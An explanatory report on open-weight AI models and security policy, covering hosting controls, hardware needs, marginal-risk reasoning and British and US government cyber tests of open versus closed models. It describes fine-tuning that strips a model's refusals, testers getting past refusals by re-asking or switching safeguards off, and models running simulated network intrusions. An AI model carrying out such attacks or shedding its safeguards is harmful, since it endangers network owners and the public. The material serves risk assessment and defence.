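# Open-weight AI models and security: what their spread means for states and non-state actors

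## What open-weight models are and who can run them

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer has published its weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds. Anyone can download them, run the model on suitable hardware and change it. A closed model stays on its developer's servers. Customers of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, for example, send text to the model over the internet and get text back.

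A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up most of its means of stopping misuse, but it also gives companies, researchers and public bodies a tool that no supplier can take away. Everyone gets the same files, including governments and non-state actors such as criminal gangs, terrorist organisations and lone attackers. Researchers and officials disagree about how much the files help non-state actors spread disinformation, break into computers or carry out attacks with partly autonomous machines, and about whether openness strengthens or weakens security overall.

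### What a developer publishes and what it keeps

A language model turns text into numbers, repeatedly combines them with stored numbers called weights, and calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Training adjusts the weights, at great expense, until the predictions are good. The weights then stay fixed and contain what the model has learned. The code that runs the calculations is comparatively short and often public, so obtaining the weights is usually enough to obtain the model.

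They can also train it further on data they choose, which is called fine-tuning and costs a small fraction of what the original training did. A company might fine-tune a general model to answer customers' questions. Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel note in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that someone could also fine-tune one for automated cyberattacks.

Many people call such models "open source", which overstates how open they are. Open-source software comes with the code from which anyone can rebuild it. A typical open-weight release leaves out the training data or the full training code (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, *Beyond the Binary*, 2025), so outsiders cannot reproduce the model from scratch. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has written a definition for AI that also covers information about the training data. Mozilla,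 the organisation behind the Firefox browser, compared sixteen notable releases with that definition for *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and found that none supplied the data recipe. Kimi K3, a very large Chinese model released in July 2026, is typical. NVIDIA's model card for it lists as undisclosed both the size of the training data and how the developer, Moonshot AI, collected it.

The missing training data makes it harder for a defender to vet a model. Nobody can read the weights as a programmer reads code, so a buyer can test how the model behaves but has little hope of finding out what went into it. The missing data hardly matters to an attacker, who needs only the weights to run and alter the model. Some licences forbid particular uses, but Özcan and colleagues judge that developers have limited power to enforce them.

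### Controls that depend on hosting

When a developer hosts a model itself, every request passes through machines it controls. Users sign in to an account, and the developer can filter requests before they reach the model and answers before they reach the user. It can also keep logs, search them for signs that someone is preparing an attack, close that person's account and report what it knows to the police. If the model turns out to be more dangerous than expected, the developer can quickly change it or withdraw it.

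None of this machinery comes with a weights file. The file does retain the model's trained tendency to refuse certain requests, but users can often remove that by further training. The developer can't take the file back, and people who hold copies can pass them on indefinitely. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, the policy writer Hedlin (2026) notes that a downloaded model has no "kill switch".

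Some uses of open-weight models can still be controlled, depending on where the model runs. The release of Kimi K3.1 Pro in autumn 2026 shows the different cases in turn. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* announced that the model was available on the company's own apps and through its API, an interface that lets other software call the model. The weights were to follow by 4 November. The programmer Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, tried it on 23 October at a price of $2 per million tokens sent and $10 per million received. Until the weights appeared, K3.1 Pro was in practice a closed model, because Moonshot held the accounts and could filter requests or refuse customers, as Anthropic can.

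Moonshot released the weights on schedule on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, for what TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) calls independent deployment. Other companies, known as inference providers, could then run the model on their own servers and sell access to it. Their customers need a means of payment but no special hardware. An inference provider can log and filter requests and ban users, as a developer can, but Moonshot sees none of this traffic and has no say over how strict the provider is. A customer banned by one provider can look for the same model at another.

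Moonshot had a commercial reason to let others run its models. It stopped taking new subscribers three days after unveiling the earlier Kimi K3, because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Krywko (2026) argues in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that publishing the weights could spread the model far beyond the company's own machines.

The remaining route is self-hosting, in which the user downloads the weights and runs the model on hardware they control. Prompts and answers never leave that hardware, so no outside company can read them, filter them or cut the user off. Hugging Face may have a record of the download, but copying the file from a friend's disk leaves no such record. Rented servers are a partial exception, because the company that owns them knows who is paying and can switch the machines off, even if it does not ordinarily look at the prompts.

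Self-hosting is thus the only one of these routes that others cannot observe, which limits what anyone can know about misuse. A developer or provider can report an attacker it found in its logs. Self-hosted use leaves no such logs, so investigators have to rely on seized computers, malware that contains a reference to a model, or the attackers' mistakes.

Statistics on ordinary use have the same gap. Among the ten most used models in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to many providers, open-weight models handled more text than closed ones. Mozilla reports that eight of the ten were open-weight and that seven of those eight came from China. Those figures cover only requests that went through OpenRouter. Download counts do include self-hosters, but they don't measure use, since one download may serve a student for an afternoon or a whole organisation for a year.

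### A laptop or a room of servers

Who can self-host a model depends on memory. To run the model at a useful speed, a computer has to hold all the weights in fast memory. The space needed is the number of weights multiplied by the size of each one. Developers often store each weight in 16 bits (two bytes). Users can quantise the weights, or round them, to four bits (half a byte), but this usually loses some quality.

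Qwen3.8-27B, for example, which the Chinese company Alibaba released in August 2026, has 27 billion weights (the "27B" in its name). Stored at two bytes each, the weights take up 54 gigabytes, too much for most personal computers. At half a byte each, they take up 13.5 gigabytes, so the model fits on a laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory, with some room to work. It runs slowly there but can still do useful work, and the software is free. A student or a lone attacker can afford to run it, and neither needs anyone's permission or leaves a trace with a provider. The model received more than 13,000 "likes" on Hugging Face in its first month, the fastest rise the site has recorded, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2-5个月* (2026).

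Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, about a hundred times as many. It is a "mixture of experts", a design that divides most of the model into blocks, called experts, and uses only a few at a time. According to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), 16 of 896 experts work on any one token, so 104 billion weights are active at each step. This saves a lot of computation but no memory, because the next token may need different experts and all of them have to be loaded. Quantisation can shrink the model little further, since Moonshot trained it to work with four-bit weights. Even at that precision, the download is about 1.56 terabytes.

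The vLLM project, which makes a widely used free program for running models, estimated in its *Kimi-K3* guide (2026) that the model needs at least 1,680 gigabytes of processor memory. A standard server with eight Nvidia H200 chips has 1,128, so the guide spreads the model over two such servers joined by a fast link, or over eight of the newer GB300 chips. Either setup can run K3 for a modest number of users. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for a commercial service, according to GMI Cloud, which sells hosting and so has some interest in making K3 seem hard to run.

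The cost is less certain. In a discussion on Hugging Face, users estimated that 22 new H100 chips, an older type, would cost $550,000 to $660,000, and a complete stand-alone cluster $1 million to $1.5 million. One user preferred sixteen DGX Sparks, small desktop machines from Nvidia, at about $100,000 including network equipment. These would be slow, but fast enough for one person or a small group. That user had linked sixteen of the machines before, but had not yet run K3 on them. The users are enthusiasts and corrected one another several times, so only the order of magnitude of their estimates deserves much trust.

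At roughly that cost, any state, big company or well-funded university can run the largest open-weight models in private. A ransomware gang with a few successful extortions could presumably afford it too. Most lone attackers could not. They would have to rent servers or pay a provider, and that company could then see some of their activity and intervene.

Many models need more than a laptop but less than a server room. In September 2026 Mozilla compared the best scores available at each level of hardware, using a general index of ability from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The best model that runs on a single server came within ten points of the top score, and the best on a single graphics chip came within 23. Even smaller models, those with fewer than a billion weights, account for 83% of downloads from Hugging Face among models of known size, and models with more than 100 billion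 account for 1%, according to *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), a summary by the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 of Hugging Face's summer report. The 83% figure is weak evidence about misuse, because many of the smallest models are components that sort documents or improve a search engine, not chatbots.

Running an open model takes more than hardware. In a survey of about 1,400 developers that Mozilla ran with the research firm SlashData, 27% named the price of computing as a difficulty with open models, 24% named upkeep and 23% named the complexity of deployment. Open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. These developers build products that must stay up for thousands of customers. An attacker who needs one working copy for a week has a much easier task, so the survey probably overstates the difficulty for such attackers.

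### From the Llama leak to the Chinese lead

The present situation goes back to a leak. In February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA, a family of models with 7 to 65 billion weights, to researchers who applied for access. About a week later someone posted the files for download on the web forum 4chan, and Meta requested takedowns but could not keep up with the copies. Within days the programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, a free program that ran the smallest version on a MacBook. In July Meta released the next generation, Llama 2, to the public under a licence that allowed most commercial use.

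Meta remained the best-known supplier through 2024. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimates that Meta's largest model of that year, Llama 3.1 405B, came out 71 days after the first closed model with an equal score. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, a "reasoning" model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers. R1 was comparable to OpenAI's best public reasoning model, and its licence let people do almost anything with it. Llama 4, which Meta released a few months later, was a disappointment.

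In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first language model with published weights since GPT-2 in 2019. The smaller of its two versions runs in 16 gigabytes of memory. OpenAI had postponed the release in July to do more safety testing. In those tests, it fine-tuned the model to perform malicious tasks and concluded that it was no more dangerous than models already available. Within weeks of the release, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability, but Petropoulos and colleagues found no comparable evaluations accompanying them.

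By 2026 the strongest open-weight models were mostly Chinese. In September Hedlin listed Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, Qwen3.8 and Zhipu's GLM 5.3 among them. Stan (2026) reported in *Hugging Face CEO* that Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads from Hugging Face in August. The lead was widest among the largest models. In every month from January to July, the biggest new Chinese release had at least 754 billion weights, while in five of those seven months no original American model reached 130 billion. Most American releases above 100 billion weights were Chinese models that an American company had fine-tuned, compressed or adapted to its own chips, 华尔街见闻 reported.

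American companies have since narrowed the gap. On 1 December 2026 Amazon published the weights of Ergo, which became the leading American open-weight model with a score of 323 on the index that Raschka uses. Two days later, Kimi K3.1 Pro led all open-weight models with 337, a score that a closed model had reached about three months earlier. Claude Fable 5.2, the best publicly available closed model, scored 368. K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with further training, so it is in the same size class. Anyone who wants to run the strongest open-weight model without being observed therefore still needs hardware on that scale.

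## How free access could change who can attack

Most serious attacks require hardware, skill, money, secrecy and willing help, meaning accomplices or tools that will do the work when asked. Lacking any one of these can stop a person with a motive, so lowering one barrier matters only to attackers it was stopping. Published weights lower some of these barriers far more than others.

### Five barriers and four kinds of attacker

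Any capable model can make up for some missing skill by explaining error messages, writing code or adapting existing programs. De Gregorio (2025), in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, expects such help to put new attacks within reach of people with basic technical knowledge, and to let criminal groups run more and faster operations with less overhead. Much of this help would exist even if every model were closed, but open weights also let attackers fine-tune a model for one kind of attack.

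Open weights can make it much easier for attackers to find willing help and keep their plans secret. A gang that recruits a programmer has to trust that person not to back out or go to the police. A closed model can also refuse, and its developer may be monitoring its use. With an open-weight model, attackers can avoid that monitoring by running the model themselves, and further training can stop it from refusing. Only one capable group has to do the training. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that a professional team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result, which people without those skills can then download and run. Their framework comes from the safety organisation Concordia AI and from Z.ai, the Chinese company (formerly Zhipu) that makes the GLM models.

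Open-weight models sometimes have few safeguards for an attacker to remove. The nonprofit SaferAI gave Z.ai's GLM-5.2 tasks in offensive hacking and in biology with possible weapons uses, and the model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the same model's safeguards mixed and found that they allowed help with developing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a software flaw (CAISI, 2026).

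It is less clear how much free weights save attackers in money and hardware. They spare the user the expense of training a leading model, which Rescorla (2026), *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, puts at tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, citing another estimate. But an account with a closed model also spares the user that expense, and open models are not "magically cheap" to run, as OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told Fortune (2026). A gang that can pay to run an open model can probably pay for a closed one too. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how far models get in attacking simulated networks. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that one long run cost about $85 with Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.6 and an estimated $46 with the open GLM-5.2, at the developers' list prices.

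The entries below are rough judgements, not measurements, of how much published weights lower each of the five barriers compared with a world where attackers can use only closed models.

| Barrier | Major state | Small state | Criminal gang | Lone attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | Hardly; it employs experts | Somewhat, through fine-tuning | Somewhat, through versions others have modified | Little; small models know less than closed ones |
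| Money | Hardly; it can pay for training | Much; it need not train its own model | Little | Little |
| Hardware | No change; it has the machines | No change; it can buy them | No change; it can rent, and some can buy | No change; the largest models stay out of private reach |
| Secrecy | Somewhat; no foreign company sees its requests | Much | Much | Much, if a small model is enough |
| Willing help | Hardly; it could train a model that complies | Much | Much | Much |

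On this reasoning, small states and criminal gangs gain the most, because they can obtain the hardware to run the model but could not have built it. A major state already had enough people willing to help, but it gains some speed because models can add to the work of its human operators.

Researchers disagree about how much free access helps lone attackers. De Gregorio emphasises what unskilled individuals gain, while Tse and colleagues argue that the risk from the largest models comes mainly from well-resourced actors, because running and fine-tuning those models takes serious computing power and expertise. Both can be right, since they have different models in mind, and a lone attacker can run only the smaller ones in private. That limit may not last. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Toner observes that abilities that first require a world-class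 computing cluster are often available on a high-end gaming chip within a couple of years.

### Marginal risk in six steps

Showing that a criminal could use an open-weight model doesn't show that publishing it made anyone less safe, because the same criminal might have managed with a search engine or a closed model. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, built a method around this point. They define marginal risk as the extra risk that open models create beyond closed models and existing technology, and they assess it separately for each type of misuse. One of their two worked cases is automated searching for software flaws:

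1. Name the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have. Here they range from individual hackers to state-sponsored teams looking for flaws to exploit.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models. Attackers already had automatic tools, such as "fuzzers", which feed a program unusual inputs until something breaks.
3. Describe the existing defences. Organisations layer their protections, run the same search tools on their own systems and pay outsiders who report flaws.
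4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given those tools and defences. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which malicious users had successfully automated the search with an open model. They also doubted that closed models were much safer in this respect. Security staff search for flaws every day, so a developer has trouble telling a criminal's request from a legitimate one.
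5. Ask how easily defenders could respond to any new risk. They could use language models too, and they have better access to their own systems than an intruder does.
6. State the assumptions. The main ones were that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, that they would invest in using them, and that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence.

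Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low at the time. But when they applied their method to faked sexual images of real people, they found considerable marginal risk, because users had already fine-tuned open image models on specific victims and defences were poor. They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the method's six steps and found the analysis incomplete in six of the studies. Those six might still be right about the danger, but on their own they did not show that openness had increased it.

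The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, took up the idea a few months later in a report that President Biden had ordered. In the report's *Background* chapter, NTIA counts a risk as marginal only if it meets three conditions. It must exceed the risk from comparable closed models. It must also exceed the risk from search engines, other existing technology and smaller AI models. Finally, it must come from future releases and go beyond what people can already do with public weights.

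Few risks could pass that test on the evidence available in 2024. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* (2024) called the marginal cyber risk unclear in its *Public Safety* chapter and noted that hackers might not bother to rebuild working methods around a new tool. NTIA thought that, in the near term, the models would help attackers most with phishing and similar deception. The report's summary concluded that the evidence could justify neither restrictions nor a promise never to impose them. NTIA advised the government to monitor the risks instead, especially how long open models take to match closed ones.

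### What has changed since 2024

The method is still sound, but the low rating for cyber risk rested on assumptions that have weakened, so it is worth repeating the steps before citing that rating.

CAISI judged GLM-5.2, published in June 2026, to be about as good at cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February. Defenders who can use the newest closed models still have better tools. In a preliminary assessment, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) placed Kimi K3 significantly below the most recent of those models. But better tools have not yet led to faster repairs. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* cites data from the telecoms company Verizon showing that the median organisation faced about 50% more critical flaws than a year earlier, while the average time to resolve them fully rose from 32 days to 43. Rescorla thinks the situation currently favours attackers and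 may do so for some time.

Access to closed models has changed too. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues could reasonably say that closed models offered weak protection against this kind of misuse. Brockman writes in *The Defender's Window* that in 2026 OpenAI began releasing its cyber capabilities only to trusted defenders. If such restrictions work, they increase the marginal risk of an equally capable open model. The open model itself is no more dangerous than before, but it now gives attackers capabilities they can't get from closed models.

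NTIA's problem with evidence remains because researchers mostly study models that are already out. Proof that a certain level of ability is dangerous may therefore arrive only after a model with that ability has been released. Testing before release helps, but it measures what a model can do and is less useful for predicting how many people will use it to do harm.

### The difference between two expected harms

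Marginal risk can be written as a subtraction:

marginal risk = expected harm with the weights public − expected harm with the weights withheld

The expected harm from one type of attack over a year is the number of attempts times the chance that each succeeds times the average damage of a success.

Take some invented numbers. Criminal groups make 200 attempts a year to break into hospital networks, and each success does $5 million of damage. With the tools available before a certain model's release, an attempt has a 2% chance of success, so the expected harm is 200 × 0.02 × $5 million, or $20 million. If publishing the weights raises the chance to 5%, expected harm becomes $50 million and the marginal risk is $30 million a year. Other assumptions about closed models and defenders give quite different answers:

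| Invented case | Chance of success, weights withheld | Chance of success, weights public | Marginal risk per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed models well guarded; defenders gain nothing | 2% | 5% | +$30 million |
| Closed models easy to misuse; defenders gain nothing | 4.5% | 5% | +$5 million |
| Closed models well guarded; defenders gain as much as attackers | 2% | 2% | 0 |
| Closed models easy to misuse; defenders gain a little | 4.5% | 4% | −$5 million |

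In the last case, publication makes hospitals safer even though defenders gain little. When closed models are well guarded, publication helps on balance only if defenders use the open model to cut an attack's chance of success from 5% to below 2%, a reduction of more than 60%. When closed models are easy to misuse, a reduction of just over 10% is enough. Much of the disagreement about open weights is therefore about how well closed models resist misuse. Rescorla calls the protections on hosted models "modestly effective", which would put the actual situation somewhere between the rows.

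The table assumes a fixed number of attempts. If easy secrecy and willing help drew in enough new groups to raise that number from 200 to 300, the marginal risk in the top row would rise from $30 million to $55 million. The table also leaves out the benefits of open models outside security. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot weigh these benefits against the risks, and so cannot by itself settle whether to release a model.

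NTIA's condition about weights that are already public creates a further difficulty. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the chance of success climbs from 2% to 5% over ten releases, each adding 0.3 percentage points. Each developer can truthfully report a marginal risk of only $3 million, but the ten releases together add $30 million. Developers do assess risk one release at a time, as OpenAI did when it compared gpt-oss with the open models already available. That was reasonable for a single release, but Tse and colleagues warn that such small increases can compound into a substantial one. NTIA also said that the existence of one unsafe model does not make it wise to distribute another.

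### How much time defenders have to prepare

Even if a dangerous ability will eventually be available to everyone, a delay can be worth having. When a closed model first shows that ability, defenders with access can use it to find their own weaknesses before attackers get an open-weight equivalent. AISI calls this interval preparation time, and Toner calls it an "adaptation buffer". What an organisation gains from it is again a subtraction:

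time to spare = capability gap − time needed to find and fix the flaws

AISI put the gap in cyber ability between open-weight and closed models at four to seven months in mid-2026. A hypothetical bank that takes two weeks to get access to a suitable closed model and scan its systems, then six weeks to make repairs, would finish about two to five months before open-weight models catch up. A hypothetical hospital group that waits three months for access and needs nine more to replace equipment that nobody can patch would be exposed for eight months if the gap is four months, and for five if it is seven. The bank's six-week repair time is close to the average in Verizon's data, but the other bank and hospital times are invented.

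Delaying the open model by three months therefore makes no essential difference to the bank. It still leaves the hospital exposed, but for three months less. Getting the hospital to work three months faster would have the same effect without withholding the weights from anyone. Lawfare similarly compares restricted access to closed models with a quarantine that gives defenders a head start, which is useless if they waste it.

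The subtraction makes most defenders look better off than they are, because the gap starts at the closed model's release and many organisations get access later or never. They depend on someone else to find the flaw and write the repair, so a longer gap is little use to a hospital, for example, if its supplier has not started on the patch. Aspen Digital reports that only 75 of the flaws Anthropic had disclosed to software maintainers had been patched by 22 May 2026, and that several maintainers asked the company to slow down because they could not design fixes fast enough.

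Attackers may not have to wait for a new model. Aspen Digital reports that the security engineer Niels Provos reproduced findings from Anthropic's restricted Mythos model with weaker commercial models by using a harness, which is software that organises a model's work. Those weaker models were closed, but the same approach could improve open-weight models that people have already downloaded. Toner lists a sudden improvement of this kind among the ways the buffer could fail.

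### When a mistake is permanent

Waiting can be the better choice even when immediate release looks good on average, because a developer can still publish a harmless model later but cannot take back a dangerous one.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model would stay useful for five years. Publishing it would bring a net benefit of $40 million a year if it is harmless and a net loss of $100 million a year if it is dangerous. There is a 20% chance that it is dangerous, and six months of testing would show whether it is. Publishing now has an expected value of 0.8 × $200 million − 0.2 × $500 million, or $60 million. Testing first and publishing only if the model is harmless gives up half a year of benefits but avoids all the harm, so its expected value is 0.8 × $180 million, or $144 million. If the other figures stay the same, testing first is better whenever the chance of danger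 is above about 4%.

The result depends on the tests being informative. If a model's dangers can be learned only by watching how people use it, as NTIA feared, six months of laboratory tests may cost $20 million in lost benefits and reveal little. Partly for this reason, Tse and colleagues favour intermediate steps, such as giving vetted outsiders access before the weights go public.

The case for waiting also depends on the developer being the only one who can release such a model. If a competitor will publish an equally capable one in six months anyway, waiting changes only those six months. Publishing now then brings an expected $16 million in benefits (0.8 × $20 million) and $10 million in harm (0.2 × $50 million), so it beats waiting by $6 million. The release is still irreversible, but it brings the harm forward by six months rather than adding five years of it.

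Withholding a model also has lasting drawbacks, which the example with a single developer leaves out. Researchers can't make discoveries that depend on studying the model, and companies that build on a closed service may find it expensive to leave later. Toner also objects to withholding an ability indefinitely, because as the computing power needed for it falls, the authorities have to watch more and more people with ordinary equipment, which makes control more invasive and less effective. Toner still supports delays of months or a year or two, provided defenders use the time.

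The case for publishing at once is weakest where it relies on the competitor in the example. Every developer can cite a rival that is about to publish, and each one that publishes for this reason becomes the rival that others cite. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers judge each model on its own and also check periodically whether the cumulative trend has changed the point at which a release is acceptable.

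## Cyber tests of open and closed models

The time defenders have to prepare depends on how far open-weight models trail closed ones at attacking computers. Most public measurements of this gap come from AISI in Britain and CAISI in the United States. Between July and December 2026 they published three rounds of results on open-weight models. In each round they connected models to hacking tools, gave them practice targets and recorded how far the models got without human help.

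### Short tasks and one long attack

AISI began in July with GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, which it considered candidates for the most capable open-weight model at cyber tasks. Each attempted 70 short tasks that test particular skills, such as exploiting a flaw in a program, attacking a website, breaking a cipher, or reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). Eighteen tasks suit a technical person who knows little about security, such as a data analyst. Another 25 call for one to three years of security experience, 19 for three to ten years, and 8 for more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task, of up to 2.5 million tokens each.

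GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well at all four difficulty levels as two closed models from February, Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. The comparison at the expert level is rough because that level has only eight tasks, each worth 12.5 percentage points. V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, mostly in reverse engineering, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again.

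A real intrusion combines many such skills, so AISI also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for testing whole attacks. The range it reported on in July, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines in four sections. The attacker starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to the news site TechInformed, the attacker first surveys the network and exploits a website, then steals login details and moves from machine to machine. Later steps include tampering with the system that builds the company's software, and the last is to copy data out of the network. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens.

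On average, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. V4-Pro did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the leading closed models at cyber tasks.

AISI bases its estimate of a four-to-seven-month gap on these results. It had estimated a gap of six to ten months for open-weight models from January to September 2025. The gap has probably narrowed, but the evidence is thin. The older figure comes from internal tests whose detailed results AISI did not publish, the two estimates overlap, and V4-Pro lagged by more than seven months on the simulated network. AISI gives the network results less weight because it has only a few cyber ranges. It also can't tell from the step count whether a model stalled because it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or because it couldn't keep a long task on track.

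### From a known flaw to a working exploit

Moonshot put Kimi K3 on its own service on 16 July, and UK AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment a week later, before the weights were due for release. The assessment included only a few tests because of how the model was hosted. One was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University that measures how well a model can turn a known flaw into a working exploit. It uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages.

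ExploitBench records how far a model gets in exploiting each flaw. The model first has to make V8 run the faulty code and crash. It then has to read and change memory that should be off limits, and take control of the order in which the program carries out its instructions. The final stage is arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can run code of their choice and hijack the target.

Kimi K3 scored 32.2% in a cyberattack assessment and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, while the leading American models, which the assessment didn't name, averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). K3's shortfall is more serious than these percentages suggest, because it could get partway to an exploit but achieved code execution on none of the 41 targets. The leading American models achieved it on 20, on average.

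A month earlier, Uren (2026) wrote in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that open-weight models had closed the gap. The K3 results contradict this, at least for writing exploits.

On The Last Ones, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. TechInformed points out that the later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge, so step 17 probably represents less than half the work. But K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs, which means the other nine must have averaged about 15 steps. The two most reliable closed models completed it in six and seven runs out of ten. An attacker who can retry cheaply may care more about the one success than about the average, if the failures don't alert anyone.

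The news site The Decoder suggests that K3's weakness at exploits may come from distillation, or training one model on another's answers. If Moonshot used answers from Claude, it would have collected few about advanced hacking, because Anthropic's filters block such requests. This is speculation, since Moonshot has not disclosed the training data, and Moonshot's own filtering of cyber material could also be the cause.

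### Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Mythos 5

By the end of 2026, AISI had built harder ranges. On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared Moonshot's newest open-weight model with Anthropic's restricted-access closed model from June. Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, reports that both models had the same software and hacking tools, no internet access, and up to 200 million tokens per attempt.

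The first range, "Doing Life", simulates a small company that follows basic security guidance, with antivirus software on every machine and weaker login methods switched off. The attack has 23 steps, and the model starts inside the network. K3.1 Pro completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and reached step 20 on average. Mythos 5 completed it in 2 of 10 and reached step 19 on average.

In the advanced version, the model starts outside the network without a password and has one vulnerable website to attack. The machines run up-to-date software, and user accounts have fewer privileges. K3.1 Pro succeeded once in ten attempts. Mythos 5 never succeeded, though its best attempt reached step 21.

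The hardest range, "Zero Energy", has no planted route for an attacker, and a security review had found no way in. Both models failed all 12 of their attempts.

There were too few attempts to rank the two models. Three successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate of about 7% to 65%, and two in ten are consistent with a rate of about 3% to 56%. The failures on Zero Energy are not conclusive either, because a model with a 10% success rate would still fail 12 times in a row 28% of the time. The December tests also left out exploit writing, where K3 had been weakest, so K3 may not match Mythos 5 at that skill.

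A week earlier, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that these two closed OpenAI models had solved Zero Energy in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had never solved it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), its safeguards were off and a setup error gave it a head start. Even so, the Astra models' consistent success puts them well ahead of K3.1 Pro at attacking networks.

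The comparison with Mythos 5 covers only ability, but an attacker also needs access. AISI switched off Mythos 5's safeguards for the test, which an ordinary customer can't do. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) notes that the US government had also ordered Anthropic in June to bar foreign nationals from using Mythos. K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks, though AISI neither modified it nor tried to get around its safeguards. If attackers could not get unrestricted use of Mythos 5, the release of K3.1 Pro may have added more to the risk than its lag behind closed models suggests.

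### How testers turn scores into months

The capability gap is a difference between two dates:

capability gap = release date of the open-weight model − release date of the first closed model that did as well

GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026 and did as well on the short tasks as closed models from February, so the gap is four months. Other tests and other ways of scoring give different answers:

| Open-weight model | Test and measure | Closed model for comparison | Gap |
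|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 70 short tasks, success rate | Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones, average steps | Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 70 short tasks, success rate | Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones, average steps | Sonnet 4.5, which did better | More than 7 months |
| Kimi K3 | The Last Ones, first complete attack | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | About 3 months |
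| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Doing Life, both versions | Mythos 5, June 2026 | About 4½ months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Zero Energy, complete attack | GPT-6 Astra | Not yet closed |

The three-month figure for K3 is based on a single complete attack. K3 would not have caught up at all if the standard were success in six or seven runs out of ten, which the most reliable closed models achieved. For defenders, the first success is the relevant measure if attackers can try repeatedly, while reliability matters if they get only one chance.

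#### The choice of tasks

An earlier CAISI test of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Moonshot model from November 2025, included scores for several open and closed models on two cyber benchmarks. On Cybench, a set of problems from hacking competitions, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss scored 49.5 and the closed Claude Opus 4 scored 46.9. Opus 4 came out less than three months before gpt-oss, so by this benchmark gpt-oss was less than three months behind. On CVE-Bench, which tests whether models can exploit known flaws in web applications, Opus 4 scored 66.7, K2 Thinking 50.5 and gpt-oss 42.2. By that benchmark, none of the open-weight models in the comparison had caught up with Opus 4 after more than five months.

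General benchmarks are an even poorer guide to cyber ability. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reported that when K3.1 Pro came out, it scored higher than GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis's general index. Yet K3.1 Pro never solved Zero Energy, while GPT-6 Astra solved it in every completed run.

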